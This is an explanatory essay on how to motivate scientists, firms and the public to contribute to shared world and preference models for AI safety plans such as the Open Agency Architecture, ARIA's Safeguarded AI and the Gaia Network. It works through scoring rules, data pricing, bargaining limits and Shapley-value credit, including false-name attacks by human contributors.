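# Incentives for contributing to shared public models of the world and of human preferences

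## What the shared models are and why people might not contribute

A shared world model is a common collection of models that predict how parts of the world behave and what effects actions would have. A shared preference model is a common record of what people say they want or will not accept, in a form that an AI system or a planner can use. Some plans for making powerful AI safe depend on both. In these plans, the AI proposes a course of action, and people use the world model to predict its effects and the preference model to judge whether the public would accept them. Both resources need large numbers of contributors, meaning anyone who gives a model, data or a stated preference, from science, industry and the general public. Nobody has built either resource in full, but partial versions exist, including scientific databases, collections of forecasts, and datasets in which people choose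 between AI answers.

### The Open Agency Architecture

In December 2022, David Dalrymple, a software engineer who publishes as davidad, proposed splitting an AI system into parts that learn about the world and about people's wishes, parts that plan, and parts that act. The proposal, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, made contributing to shared models a practical question.

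Suppose the task is running an electricity grid. AI services that he calls modellers would write descriptive models of the power stations, the weather and the demand, starting from real data and human experts' existing ideas. The experts would review the models rather than write them line by line, much as programmers review one another's code, and would comment in ordinary language. A version-control system would record every edit, who has reviewed it, and where reviewers defer to one another or agree to disagree. Other AI services, the elicitors, would help people express their wishes in the formal language of the same model, for example by specifying how long a hospital can go without mains power or how much a household would pay to avoid a blackout. Some elicitors would look for outcomes that satisfy every recorded wish but that people would hate, because those outcomes show what people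 forgot to ask for.

In the planning stage that follows, the system trains candidate policies (a policy is a rule for what the AI does in each situation), and a bargaining solver works out how much each policy is worth to each stakeholder. The solver picks a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one stakeholder without being worse for another. A checking program must then prove, against the whole world model, that the policy keeps the chance of serious harm below a stated bound. The stakeholders then decide whether to deploy it, for example by a weighted majority vote. The proof holds only for the world as the model describes it, so if the model leaves something out, the real chance of harm could exceed the bound.

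On davidad's account, contributors need to supply less than it might seem. He expected the world model mostly to consolidate science that people already understand, and he thought that getting through the present period of danger "does not require loading very much of human values". It would be enough to specify conservative limits on the worst outcomes and some baseline of good ones, such as everyone keeping access to the resources behind their previous standard of living. But he also wanted a group of people to understand the entire world model, which would take a great deal of reviewing. As evidence that reviewing can scale, he cites Google's codebase, where, he writes, at least three people have reviewed every one of several billion lines. Google pays its reviewers, but none of the ten components in his plan includes paying anyone.

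### Safeguarded AI in late 2026

In March 2024 davidad marked the post as largely outdated and sent readers to Safeguarded AI, his research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described the aim at the time as a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a given job, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials.

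The programme has since moved well away from that aim. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that he had stopped the strand meant to develop specialised AI systems because he now expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA named Nora Ammann to succeed him as programme director, and he stayed on as technical advisor. Ammann wrote in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the programme also changed course because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had £59m in funding in December 2026, and £22m was going to eight projects that test whether AI can help prove software and hardware secure. It ends in late 2027.

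The idea of a shared world model remains mainly in the tools for writing such models. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams at Edinburgh, Oxford, York, Bristol, Pisa and elsewhere that set out to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models and safety requirements. Ammann also still treats human preferences as a subject for research, asking how to let varied groups deliberate over acceptable risk and how to combine their preferences by bargaining when much about those preferences is uncertain. She names climate, epidemics, biodiversity and the economy as subjects the tools might later help scientists model.

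So ARIA is paying mostly for the means of building a world model and only a little for the contents. Producing the contents looks laborious. ARIA describes a grant-funded team under the start-up HASH that interviewed more than 80 people in biopharmaceutical supply chains to model how those chains work, and this covered only one part of one industry. It is unsettled what would lead people to keep building such models after the grants stop. One of Ammann's open questions is how to look after an open-source commons, including its maintenance, standards and community of contributors.

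### Familiar incentives or new institutions

The designers of the Gaia Network, an alternative route to the same goals as davidad's plan, had raised this difficulty in December 2023, although they broadly liked his plan. They thought it could succeed only if essentially all scientists and industry researchers contributed to the world model and a significant part of the world's population contributed to the preference model. The plan did not explain why any of them would. It would also apparently require new institutions, which the designers saw as an added risk. They found it implausible that the way scientists collaborate at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, could grow a thousandfold without breaking down.

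Gaia's designers proposed to encourage contributions through incentives that businesses already respond to. Gaia would work somewhat like the Web. Each organisation would host models of whatever it knows best, such as a farm or a supply chain, and others would query them. An accounting system inside the network would put a price on better predictions. One of the designers gave the example of a company with a diet-planning app that wants to sell anonymised data to hedge funds. Today it has to negotiate with each fund separately and has no principled way to set a price. On the network, it would publish a specification once, and the network would find buyers and a fair price.

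The evidence for this is thin. The designers built a demonstration in 2023 with conservation and farming projects in Colombia, and they report that the pilot users kept asking for a finished product. But they had not fully built the economic part or the part that decides whose models to trust. The pilot is therefore evidence that a local model is useful to the person who runs it, but not that payment would bring in models from strangers. One of the designers conceded that joining the network would bring little or no advantage while it had only a few models. That designer expected companies to build separate products first and connect them later, once sharing was worth money to them.

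Davidad's plan also needs fewer contributors than "essentially all scientists" if he is right that most of the science already exists and that a few firm limits can stand in for the full range of human values. But even a few thousand specialists would need a reason to spend their spare time reviewing someone else's model of, say, a power station.

People also disagree about whether the models should be public at all. Some who have studied the architecture think that its formal models need not be open and probably should not be, since outsiders could use them to train more capable AI systems. They acknowledge that a project that has to guard against theft will find it harder to recruit researchers from many countries. They might accept openness if training an AI inside the model were so expensive that no other group could afford it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety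 as a Global Public Good*, describe the same tension across AI safety, because some safety measures advance AI capabilities and others require them. ARIA's current compromise is to make its tools open by default, while Ammann allows that applications may contain proprietary or sensitive parts.

Whether familiar incentives are enough depends heavily on the answer to this question, because people can sell only what they can withhold.

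### Public goods and free riding

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Blomquist and colleagues give a stable climate as an example. Ocean fish are not a public good, because fishing depletes them, even though nobody can fence them off. Satellite networks are not one either, because their owners can shut out anyone who does not pay, even though one person's use leaves no less for the next. A world model that anyone may download is a public good, but if its owner requires a subscription, it becomes what economists call a club good.

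Public goods are prone to free riding, which means using a shared resource without sharing the cost of producing it. Suppose there are 1,000 laboratories, and contributing a model costs its maker 10. The model is worth 0.05 to each laboratory, including the maker. The group gains 1,000 × 0.05 − 10 = 40, but the maker's net gain is 0.05 − 10 = −9.95. The maker therefore keeps the model to itself, as does every other laboratory that makes the same calculation.

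If all 1,000 had contributed a model, each would have had a net gain of 40. A laboratory that stayed out while the other 999 contributed would have gained 999 × 0.05 = 49.95, with nothing to deduct, so a laboratory has a reason not to contribute even when it is confident that the others will.

More generally, suppose a contribution costs its maker c and gives each of N users a benefit b. It is worth making for the group when Nb > c, but for the maker only when b > c. In the example, any model worth between 0.01 and 10 to each laboratory is worth making for the group but not for the laboratory that would make it. This range widens as the number of users grows, which is awkward for a resource meant to serve everybody.

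There are several ways to get the model made anyway. A levy of 0.01 on each laboratory would cover the maker's cost and leave everyone 0.04 ahead, provided that somebody has the power to collect it. Public research money, including ARIA's, is a levy of this sort. A maker able to restrict access to the model could instead charge the other 999 laboratories 0.04 each and make a profit of about 30. This is the familiar profit incentive, but it excludes laboratories that value the model at less than the fee, although serving them would cost nothing. Or the model might be worth 12 to one laboratory alone, which would then contribute regardless of what the others did. Blomquist and colleagues, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, call actors in this position a "privileged group" and suggest that states may sometimes be one. A large AI company that needed a good world model for its own products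 might be another.

### What each contributor would give up

The cost of 10 stands for quite different things depending on who bears it.

A contributing scientist would submit a model with its data and assumptions, in a formal language that few scientists know, and would review other people's work. This takes time away from the scientist's own papers. Releasing a model early also puts priority, the recognition for publishing a result first, at risk, because a rival can use the model to publish sooner. The AI modellers in davidad's plan would reduce the time required but not the risk of losing priority.

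Firms know things that laboratories don't, such as how a plant behaves as its parts wear out or how much stock a warehouse really holds. Much of this knowledge is a trade secret, valuable because competitors don't have it. Ammann suggests methods such as zero-knowledge proofs as a possible remedy. These let a firm show that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it, though she adds that adapting them to the scale of the problem needs further work. They would also be only a partial remedy, because a proof that a component is safe gives other people much less to build on than a model of the component would.

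Members of the public would say what they want and which risks they accept. An answer may take only minutes, but a considered one takes longer, and one answer among millions barely affects the result, so people get little back for thinking hard. They also give up some privacy, because a record detailed enough to guide an AI system may reveal a person's health, faith or politics. This is one reason for the interest in data trusts, where an independent trustee manages members' data. People with strong views do have a reason to take part that a laboratory with a model of soil chemistry does not, because they care which preferences the common record favours, but this also tempts them to exaggerate.

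### Taking part, honesty, quality and credit

Persuading people to bear these costs addresses only one of four separate problems, that of participation. The 1,000 laboratories fail at it because nobody contributes, even though everyone would benefit from the contributions.

Even if everybody contributes, some may do so dishonestly. An electricity company might submit a model that understates how often its power station breaks down, because a planner who knew the truth would send business elsewhere. A resident might claim that a new power line would be unbearable when it would only be a nuisance, hoping to get a better deal.

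Even honest contributions can be wrong. The engineer who models the power station may believe every number in the file and still have left out the effect of a heatwave. Software can catch some faults. For example, the database in the infrastructure that Ammann describes could reject a mathematical claim without a valid proof. But a proof starts from assumptions about the power station, and somebody has to check those against the real one. Careless answers about preferences are harder to detect, because they leave nothing that anyone else can check.

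It is hard to work out how much credit each contributor to a joint result deserves. A version history shows who changed what, but not how much each change improved the final forecast, and two models that are useless apart may be valuable together. Without some way to divide credit, an organiser cannot pay people in proportion to what they add, and scientists cannot show their share of the work when they apply for a job.

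A remedy for one of these problems can worsen another. If an organiser pays a flat sum for every model, more people will take part, and some will send in careless or invented work. Publishing contributors' names gives scientists credit, but it may deter people who would state an unpopular preference only in private.

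## Theory: paying contributors for better predictions

An organiser who pays a flat sum for every contribution will attract careless ones. Paying for accuracy is an alternative, but only some ways of doing it encourage honest reports. Suppose an organiser wants to know the chance that a power station will get through the winter without a breakdown, and pays each contributor an amount equal to the probability they gave to the actual outcome. An engineer who believes the chance is 0.8, and reports 0.8, expects to earn 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Reporting 1 instead raises the expected payment to 0.8. Anyone who thinks a breakdown is less likely than not would also expect to earn the most by reporting 1, so the organiser could not tell a hunch from near certainty.

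### The logarithmic scoring rule

Under a proper scoring rule, reporting one's true probability gives the highest expected payment. To derive such a rule, let s(r) be the payment to a contributor who gave probability r to the outcome that occurs. The contributor believes that the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, but may report different numbers, r₁, r₂, r₃, as long as they add up to 1. The expected payment is

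p₁s(r₁) + p₂s(r₂) + p₃s(r₃) + …

At the best report, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another brings no gain, so pᵢs′(rᵢ) must be the same for every outcome (s′ is the slope of s). If honesty is to be best, this must hold when each rᵢ equals pᵢ, whatever the contributor happens to believe. With three or more outcomes, that is possible only if p × s′(p) equals the same number b for every p. The function whose slope is b/p is the logarithm, so

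s(p) = a + b ln p,

where a is a fixed fee and b sets the stakes. The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, notes that this is the only proper rule under which the payment depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome. Other proper rules, such as the quadratic one, also take account of how the contributor spread the remaining probability.

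The power station question has only two outcomes. If we leave out the fee and set b to 1, a contributor who believes the probability is p and reports r has an expected payment of p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). The slope of this expression with respect to r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive when r is below p, zero when they are equal and negative when r is above p. The expected payment is therefore highest when the contributor reports p. The engineer who believes 0.8 would lose 0.04 on average by reporting 0.9 instead, and would risk an unlimited loss by reporting 1, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

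The derivation assumes that contributors care only about the expected payment. But an electricity company that wants a planner's business also cares what the planner believes. If the company believes the probability is 0.8 but could win a contract worth £100,000 by reporting 0.9, the organiser would have to set b above about £2.25m to deter the lie. The rule therefore suits disinterested experts much better than firms reporting on their own equipment.

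### Paying for the improvement on the last forecast

Paying each forecaster separately has two drawbacks for a shared resource. Fifty engineers who know the same thing would collect fifty payments, and the organiser would have to merge fifty forecasts. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes the research on merging forecasts as mostly discouraging. A betting market produces a single figure, but it needs people on both sides of a bet. If one person knows something about the power station and everyone else knows they don't, nobody will take the bet.

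Hanson's market scoring rule pays each contributor for improving on the last forecast. Anyone may change the single public forecast at any time. When the outcome is known, each contributor receives the score of the forecast they left minus the score of the forecast they found. Contributors cannot affect the score of the forecast they found, so they maximise their expected payment by maximising the expected score of their own forecast, which means reporting honestly.

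Take a contributor who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8. If the station runs all winter, the contributor earns ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, and if it breaks down, the contributor loses 0.92, because ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. Someone who really believes 0.8 expects to gain 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.19. Two more contributors might then change the forecast again:

| Change to the forecast | Payment if the station runs | Payment if it breaks down |
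|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.12 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 to 0.7 | −0.25 | 1.10 |
| Sponsor's total | 0.34 | −0.51 |

The intermediate forecasts cancel out, so the sponsor's total depends only on the opening forecast of 0.5 and the closing forecast of 0.7, however many people took part. If the station breaks down, the sponsor makes money, because the contributors as a group moved the forecast the wrong way.

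The most the sponsor can lose on a yes/no question that opens at 0.5 is b × ln 2, or about 0.69b, which is £693 if b is £1,000. For other opening forecasts, Hanson gives an upper limit on the sponsor's expected loss: b times the entropy of the opening forecast, −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, where qᵢ is the forecast probability of outcome i. Entropy measures how uncertain a forecast is. A sponsor who opens at 0.9 and believes that forecast should expect to lose at most 0.33b, but could lose as much as 2.30b if the unlikely outcome occurs and the contributors predicted it.

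The logarithmic version also suits a world model, whose parts depend on one another. Ten yes/no questions about a grid have 1,024 combinations of answers. Letting people forecast every combination, such as a breakdown together with a heatwave, costs the sponsor no more than ten separate questions would, because the entropy of a joint forecast never exceeds the sum of the entropies of its parts. A contributor who changes only the chance of a breakdown given a heatwave does not change the forecast chance of a heatwave, so specialists do not overwrite one another's work. However, updating all the linked forecasts takes more computation, and in the worst case it becomes infeasible as questions are added.

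The rule also has requirements that would limit who contributes and to what. Contributors must deposit enough to cover their largest possible loss, which is 0.92 in the example. Hanson acknowledges that people who report more than once may be tempted to mislead others at first and profit by correcting the forecast later. Most importantly, somebody must be able to check the outcome. A forecast of what would happen if the operator closed the station can earn or lose money only if the operator closes it, but a planner also needs forecasts for all the options it will reject.

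The rule also needs a sponsor to fund the payments. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) reports that IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, funded two large forecasting projects of this kind. For a public good, the sponsor's money serves the same purpose as the levy that the 1,000 laboratories needed, except that it goes to whoever improves the forecast.

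### How the Gaia Network would price information

The Gaia Network is meant to work without a central sponsor. The people who use information would pay for it, and the price would depend on how much it improves their predictions.

The unit of account is free energy, a term some neuroscientists have adopted from physics. *Free Energy and Network Structure* (2025) summarises their theory that living things keep themselves in order by minimising a quantity that tracks surprise. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to what was then observed. If a model gave frost a probability of 0.5, its surprise when frost comes is 0.69. If it gave frost a probability of 0.8, its surprise is 0.22. The difference of 0.47 equals the market scoring rule's payment for moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8. The exact surprise of a complicated model is often too laborious to calculate,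 so software calculates an upper limit, the variational free energy, which equals the surprise plus a penalty for the error in the model's approximate beliefs. Both quantities are measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

Each node of the network holds a model of some part of the world, such as a farm, together with the data behind it. When new data arrive, the node updates its model and calculates how far its free energy has fallen. If the node also plans actions, it calculates how far the data have lowered its expected free energy, which measures how badly its best plan is likely to fall short of its intended outcomes. The data's value to the node is the sum of the two falls. This value can be negative, for example when a faulty sensor makes the predictions worse. The node records the value and the data's source in a private ledger. It values a proposed change to its model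 in the same way.

From this record, the node estimates what one more item of a certain kind from a certain source would be worth, and will pay at most that much. The seller has a minimum price, which might cover the cost of collecting the data and running the computers, or might be zero if the seller wants to give the data away. The node and the seller bargain over a price between these limits. When they agree, the seller sends the data and the node credits the seller with the price on a ledger shared by the whole network.

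Suppose a farm's node estimates that a neighbour's rainfall readings will be worth 3 nats, the neighbour will accept as little as 1, and they agree on a price of 2. If the readings turn out to be worth only 0.5, the farm has overpaid. The designers intend this to happen sometimes. The farm's node will bid less for that neighbour's readings next time, and a seller whose data are repeatedly worth less than buyers paid will lose customers.

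The designers use two farms to explain why such a market would favour general knowledge. Alice has a model that predicts her Wisconsin farm extremely well but contains nothing about any other farm, so nobody will buy it. If she gives it away, someone may adapt it to another farm and profit from the adapted version without owing her anything. She therefore has a reason to split the model into a general layer, with information such as the average growth rate of maize anywhere, and a local layer for her own fields. Bob, who farms in New Zealand, can build his own model from the general layer. As they each collect data, they can trade updated estimates of the general quantities.

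This is roughly how scientists would like knowledge to accumulate. But an AI that runs a grid also needs the local layer for every power station on it. The grid operator may be the only customer for each of these layers, so Alice's incentive does little for that part of the world model.

### What a fall in free energy measures

The accounting has a flaw in its simplest form. Suppose a node has data D and receives further data D′. The probability of both together is the probability of D times the probability of D′ given D, so the total surprise is

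−ln P(D, D′) = −ln P(D) − ln P(D′ given D).

If the data are discrete, that is, counts or categories such as frost and no frost, the last probability cannot exceed 1, so the last term cannot be negative. More observations can therefore never lower the total surprise, which statisticians call the negative log evidence. A node that valued data by how much they lowered this total would never find any worth buying. The same holds for the upper limit if the node had already fitted its model as well as it could.

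Suppose a node initially assigns equal probability to every possible frequency of frost. It gives the first night a 1/2 probability of frost and, if frost occurs, gives the second night 2/3. If both nights are frosty, its total surprise is ln 2 = 0.69 after the first and ln 3 = 1.10 after the second. The node has learned something about frost, but its accounts show the 0.41 increase in total surprise as a loss.

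With continuous data, such as rainfall, the total can fall, but it also depends on the units. Recording rainfall in millimetres instead of metres adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the surprise of every reading.

The remedy is to value data by how well they help the node to predict other data, T:

value of D′ = ln P(T given D and D′) − ln P(T given D).

In the example, the second frosty night raises the node's forecast of frost on the third night from 2/3 to 3/4. The second night's observation is worth ln(9/8) = 0.12 nats if the third night is frosty and −0.29 nats if it isn't. The choice of units no longer matters, because it affects both terms equally. This is the market scoring rule again, with T as the event.

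Changes to a model are less of a problem, because the designers would compare the old and new versions on the same data, so the new version can have lower surprise. But a seller who has already seen those data can write a model to fit them, so here too a fair test uses data the seller has not seen.

The repaired version pays later than the original because the node has to wait for T. Someone also has to decide what T should contain. The repair does not settle how much a nat is worth, either. Learning the result of a fair coin toss removes the same 0.69 nats of surprise when the toss decides who makes lunch as when it decides whether an engineer inspects a dam. Expected free energy partly accounts for what is at stake, but each node calculates it from its own aims. The designers accept that they would need exchange rates between fields, and that turning free energy into prices raises questions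 they had not settled.

### Buying information before seeing it

Even with a sound measure of value, buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow identified this problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He suggested that buyers might instead go by the "average value of information in that class as revealed by past experience". The Gaia node uses almost exactly this rule to set its highest bid.

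Pricing data by averages works badly when quality varies. If a source's data have been worth 2 nats on average, the node will offer at most 2. At that price, the source won't sell a dataset worth 6 that cost the equivalent of 4 to collect, but will sell a worthless one that cost nothing. A newcomer with no record can expect only what the average stranger's data are worth. Arrow concluded that buyers who rely on averages will buy the wrong amount of information and that it will often go to the wrong people.

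The seller also has a problem, because anyone who buys the information can copy it at almost no cost and undercut the original seller. Arrow thought legal protection could help only partly, because using information productively tends to reveal it. On the Gaia Network, a farm that bought Alice's general layer could update it slightly and sell the result.

The designers considered using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, to verify that a node's free energy had fallen while keeping its model private. If such a proof were available before a sale, a buyer could learn what the data would be worth without seeing them. But one designer doubted that the technique would be efficient enough for machine-learned models.

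The market scoring rule avoids Arrow's information paradox. The contributor discloses the forecast for everyone to use, and the sponsor pays once its value can be judged from the outcome.

### Bargaining over the price

Bargaining brings its own losses. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered one seller with a single object and one buyer, each of whom knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. They proved that, if the two ranges of possible values overlap and every value within them is possible, no set of rules can satisfy all of these conditions:

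- each side does best by stating its true value;
- neither side expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider adds money;
- the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more.

In their main example, both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. The seller has a reason to ask for more than their true value, and the buyer has a reason to offer less. In equilibrium, a seller with value v asks for ⅔v + ¼ and a buyer with value v offers ⅔v + 1⁄12. Suppose the seller values the object at 0.5 and the buyer values it at 0.7. The seller asks for 0.58 and the buyer offers 0.55, so they don't trade, although both could have gained. They trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least ¼.

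Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rules would do better in this example without outside money. Seven in sixteen worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the traders lose only about 16% of the possible gains. Making every worthwhile trade happen would take an average subsidy of 1/6 per pair of traders, equal to the average gain per pair from those trades.

How far this applies to data depends on the seller. Sellers keep the original, so handing over a copy may cost them nothing. If everyone knows that it costs nothing, the theorem does not apply, and trade at a price of zero would be efficient, although it would not cover the cost of collecting the data. But a firm that would lose a trade secret has a minimum price above zero, which only the firm knows. Such firms hold much of the data a shared world model would need.

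A fixed price list would not solve the problem in general. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, note that fixing the price from outside removes the impossibility for a single object, if one counts only the trades both sides would accept at that price. They prove that the impossibility returns with several units or several kinds of goods, and a data market would have many kinds.

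On the Gaia Network, software nodes would do the bargaining, but owners control their nodes, so the nodes may not all run the same honest program. The designers expect sellers to set prices based on what they believe about each buyer, which gives a buyer's owner good reason to make the node understate what it would pay.

### Free science hubs and trust models

Even if buyers could see what they were getting and everyone bargained honestly, a price would still shut some users out. Suppose a model's value to each of the 1,000 laboratories ranges from 0 to 0.1, spread evenly. The seller earns most by charging 0.05. Half the laboratories buy, and the seller earns 25, well above the cost of 10. The other half go without, so a quarter of the model's potential value is lost. Arrow thought any system that rewards discovery through sales has this problem. In his view, information should be free to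 use, apart from the cost of passing it on, but then selling it rewards nobody for producing it.

Part of the designers' answer was to give information away through "science hubs", independent nodes that would offer reference versions of the most general models for free, collect updated estimates from the other nodes and return the combined result to everyone. Their stated reason was that in a pure market, nodes might agree on common general models only very slowly. The hubs would also stop prices from excluding anyone from the general layer, the part that most resembles a shared world model. But the hubs would need another source of money, and the designers listed taxing nodes' profits to pay for public goods as an open question.

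Their fuller answer to the worry about bad data was that nodes would maintain trust models, which would use a dataset's source and that source's record to predict how likely the dataset is to be bogus. These would be ordinary models on the network and could be traded and corrected like any other. The network would never delete anything, so a flood of false models could add noise but not destroy what was already there, and a node that discovered a deception could recalculate without the false information. Buyers might also receive public funding for sharing what they had learned about unreliable sellers.

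A trust model of this kind should work against a seller who is often wrong about things that buyers can soon check. It offers less protection against one who builds a good record and then sells a single false model when the stakes are high. In the comments on their primer, *Gaia Network*, the designers said that trust modelling and collusion detection do not follow from the basic design, that they had not yet developed either, and that both remained a research bet. They also expected the network to need conventional governance and law for a very long time.

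The payment rule also doesn't settle who deserves credit for a joint result. A node values data when they arrive, so if two sellers offer identical readings, the first is paid the full value and the second gets nothing. One of the designers was quite certain that trade in free energy would not produce good credit assignment on its own. In the seminar *Gaia*, Rafael Kaufmann later listed contribution tracking and credit assignment among the network's key design challenges. In an earlier design, Kaufmann and the Digital Gaia team had suggested Shapley values, which average a contributor's added value over every possible order of arrival.

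### The Fangorn pilot

The designers' company, Digital Gaia, ran its 2023 pilot on a prototype called Fangorn. The main partner was Savimbo, a science and conservation organisation that manages community-led projects in Colombia. Each Fangorn node represented one plot of land. It selected a suitable model and data, estimated the land's condition, predicted how it would change and, where the model allowed, recommended what to do. It then shared its estimates with the other nodes. The team used GPT-4 to turn published research, field reports and expert knowledge into the model's code, which is close to the job davidad gave his AI modellers.

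The projects supplied their own data, which Fangorn combined with public satellite images to assess how well each project was doing. Investors, donors and buyers of carbon credits could use the assessment to decide which projects to fund. The projects had a commercial reason to contribute because they wanted funding and funders wanted evidence.

They also had a reason to exaggerate, and the payment system and trust models were unfinished. The designers argued that a small, controlled pilot could do without either, which is reasonable when the organisers know all the participants. But so run, the pilot cannot show whether the network would catch a project that overstated the carbon in its soil.

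Readers of the proposal pressed for a concrete example. One wanted to hear about a particular person building a particular AI tool, the problems that person faces today, and how the network would reduce them, ideally confirmed by someone who had built such a tool. This reader had tried to read everything the designers linked to and could not think of an example. The designers replied that people in farming and conservation had told them funders held back because they could not check claims about impact. For example, funders could not tell why a model assumed a certain amount of carbon in a hectare of soil. This is a real problem, but a trustworthy assessment service could reduce it without a market in free energy.

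The primer that followed gave more examples, all set a few years in the future. In one, a plant geneticist links the quantities in a maize study to the network, receives the pooled estimates from earlier studies as a starting point, and sends back updated estimates without releasing the underlying data. Another reader asked why scientists would change how they work to join, when most barely know the statistical methods involved. One of the designers agreed that few people were likely to adopt it, and said the network would be feasible only if AI tools did most of the work.

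## Theory: dividing credit and deterring fabricated data

Unlike the Gaia Network's accounts, the Shapley value does not favor whichever of two identical datasets arrives first. But it divides credit among all submissions, which may include copies or fabricated data.

### The Shapley value

Let v(C) be the value of a model trained on the data of a group of contributors C. When contributor i joins the group, the value rises by v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C), which economists call i's marginal contribution. With n contributors there are n! possible orders of joining, and the Shapley value is the average of i's marginal contributions over all of them:

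φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)],

where the sum runs over the n! orders and Pᵢ is the group of contributors who come before i in each.

Suppose A and B hold the same data, worth 60 to the model. Whoever joins first adds 60 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each of them (60 + 0)/2 = 30. A rule that paid contributors only for what the model would lose without them would pay both nothing, because each can replace the other.

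People call this division fair because it is the only one that meets four conditions, which Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, set out:

- the shares add up to the value of the whole;
- contributors who add the same amount to every group get the same share;
- a contributor who adds nothing to any group gets nothing;
- if the total value is the sum of two separate values, each contributor's share is the sum of their shares in the two.

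The Shapley value also tends to pay more for data that nobody else has. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares a contributor who has 300 unique data points with another whose 250 points all appear in a third contributor's larger dataset. The duplicated data are worth slightly more on their own (0.135 against 0.131), but the unique data have the higher Shapley value (0.049 against 0.042).

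### Submitting the same data under two names

Now suppose A submits its data twice, under two names. The organiser sees three contributors with the same data. Whichever joins first adds 60 and the others add nothing. Each comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets 20. A collects 40 and B falls to 20, although the model is no better than before. With nine names, A would collect 54 and leave B with 6.

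Han and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If data have diminishing returns and a copy adds nothing to a group that already has the original, copying under a second name never lowers the copier's total Shapley payment and can raise it. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports an experiment in which one party held examples of the digits 0 and 8 and the other held examples of 2 and 8. As the second party added up to four copies of its data under new names, its combined share rose and the first party's fell.

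Fairness requires equal shares for three identical datasets, regardless of who owns them, so a contributor who submits two of the three receives two shares. A fair split of credit among submitted datasets therefore does not necessarily reward honest submission.

A can also gain without copying anything. Suppose that A's and B's data are useless apart but worth 60 together, so each gets 30. If A splits its data between two names, and the model needs all three parts, each part gets 20 and A again collects 40. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls this kind of splitting a "shell company attack". Burnat and Davidson (2026) use a similar example in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* to prove that no rule can both pay exact Shapley values to the submitted names and stop every contributor from gaining by using more names.

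One alternative is the Banzhaf value, which averages a contributor's marginal contributions over all the groups that the others could form, giving each group equal weight. When A copies its data, each of the three names adds 60 to one of four possible groups and nothing to the rest, so each gets 15. A still collects 30 in total, but B's payment falls from 30 to 15, and the payments total only 45. If the organiser scaled them up to distribute the full 60, each name would get 20 and A would again gain from copying.

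Burnat and Davidson propose grouping near-identical data before calculating the shares and paying for each group once. In their simulation with eight contributors, copying data under several names raised the attacker's pay to 1.74 times the honest level, and grouping reduced it to 0.96 times. But splitting data among three names without overlap paid about 1.6 times the honest level with or without grouping, because nothing in the data showed that the names had one owner.

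Grouping can also do harm by merging the data of honest contributors if the software identifies copies too readily. In a simulation with a 40% rate of false merges and equal payments to every name in a group, the attacker earned 2.46 times the honest amount. No single similarity threshold suits all data. A threshold that stopped the attack on photographs let it succeed on news articles.

An organiser can also check identities or charge for each name. In the example, a second name earns A an extra 10, so a fee above 10 would make the second name unprofitable, but it would also deter honest contributors whose data are worth less than the fee. Checking identities is fairly easy when contributors are registered companies, but much harder when a resource accepts models from anyone on the internet.

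### A validation set that contributors cannot see

Sim and colleagues describe several ways that a contributor with only one name can still manipulate the organiser's measure of value. If the measure is the amount of data, the contributor can raise it by repeating every entry. Repetition also raises some measures of how much a dataset reduces uncertainty about the model. Some of these uncertainty measures depend only on the inputs, such as the temperature at a power station, so a firm could falsify the outputs without lowering the measured value of its data. Contributors who know which test data the organiser will use can leave out any data that does not help on that test.

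Their remedy is to have a mediator keep a validation set T, which no contributor has seen. The value of a group's data is then

v(C) = ln P(T given C's data) − ln P(T),

and each contributor receives the Shapley value calculated from v. This is the logarithmic scoring rule with T as the event. It is also the repaired form of the Gaia Network's accounts, averaged over all the data that might have arrived earlier.

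The earlier frost example shows why a contributor expects to earn less here by copying data. A contributor who has recorded one frosty night puts the chance of frost on another night, the only one in the validation set, at 2/3. Submitting the record once moves the model's forecast from 1/2 to 2/3, which earns 0.288 if there is frost and −0.405 if there isn't, so the contributor expects to earn 0.057. Submitting it twice, as if it were two nights, makes the model overconfident. The forecast moves to 3/4, which earns 0.405 or −0.693, and the expected payment falls to 0.039.

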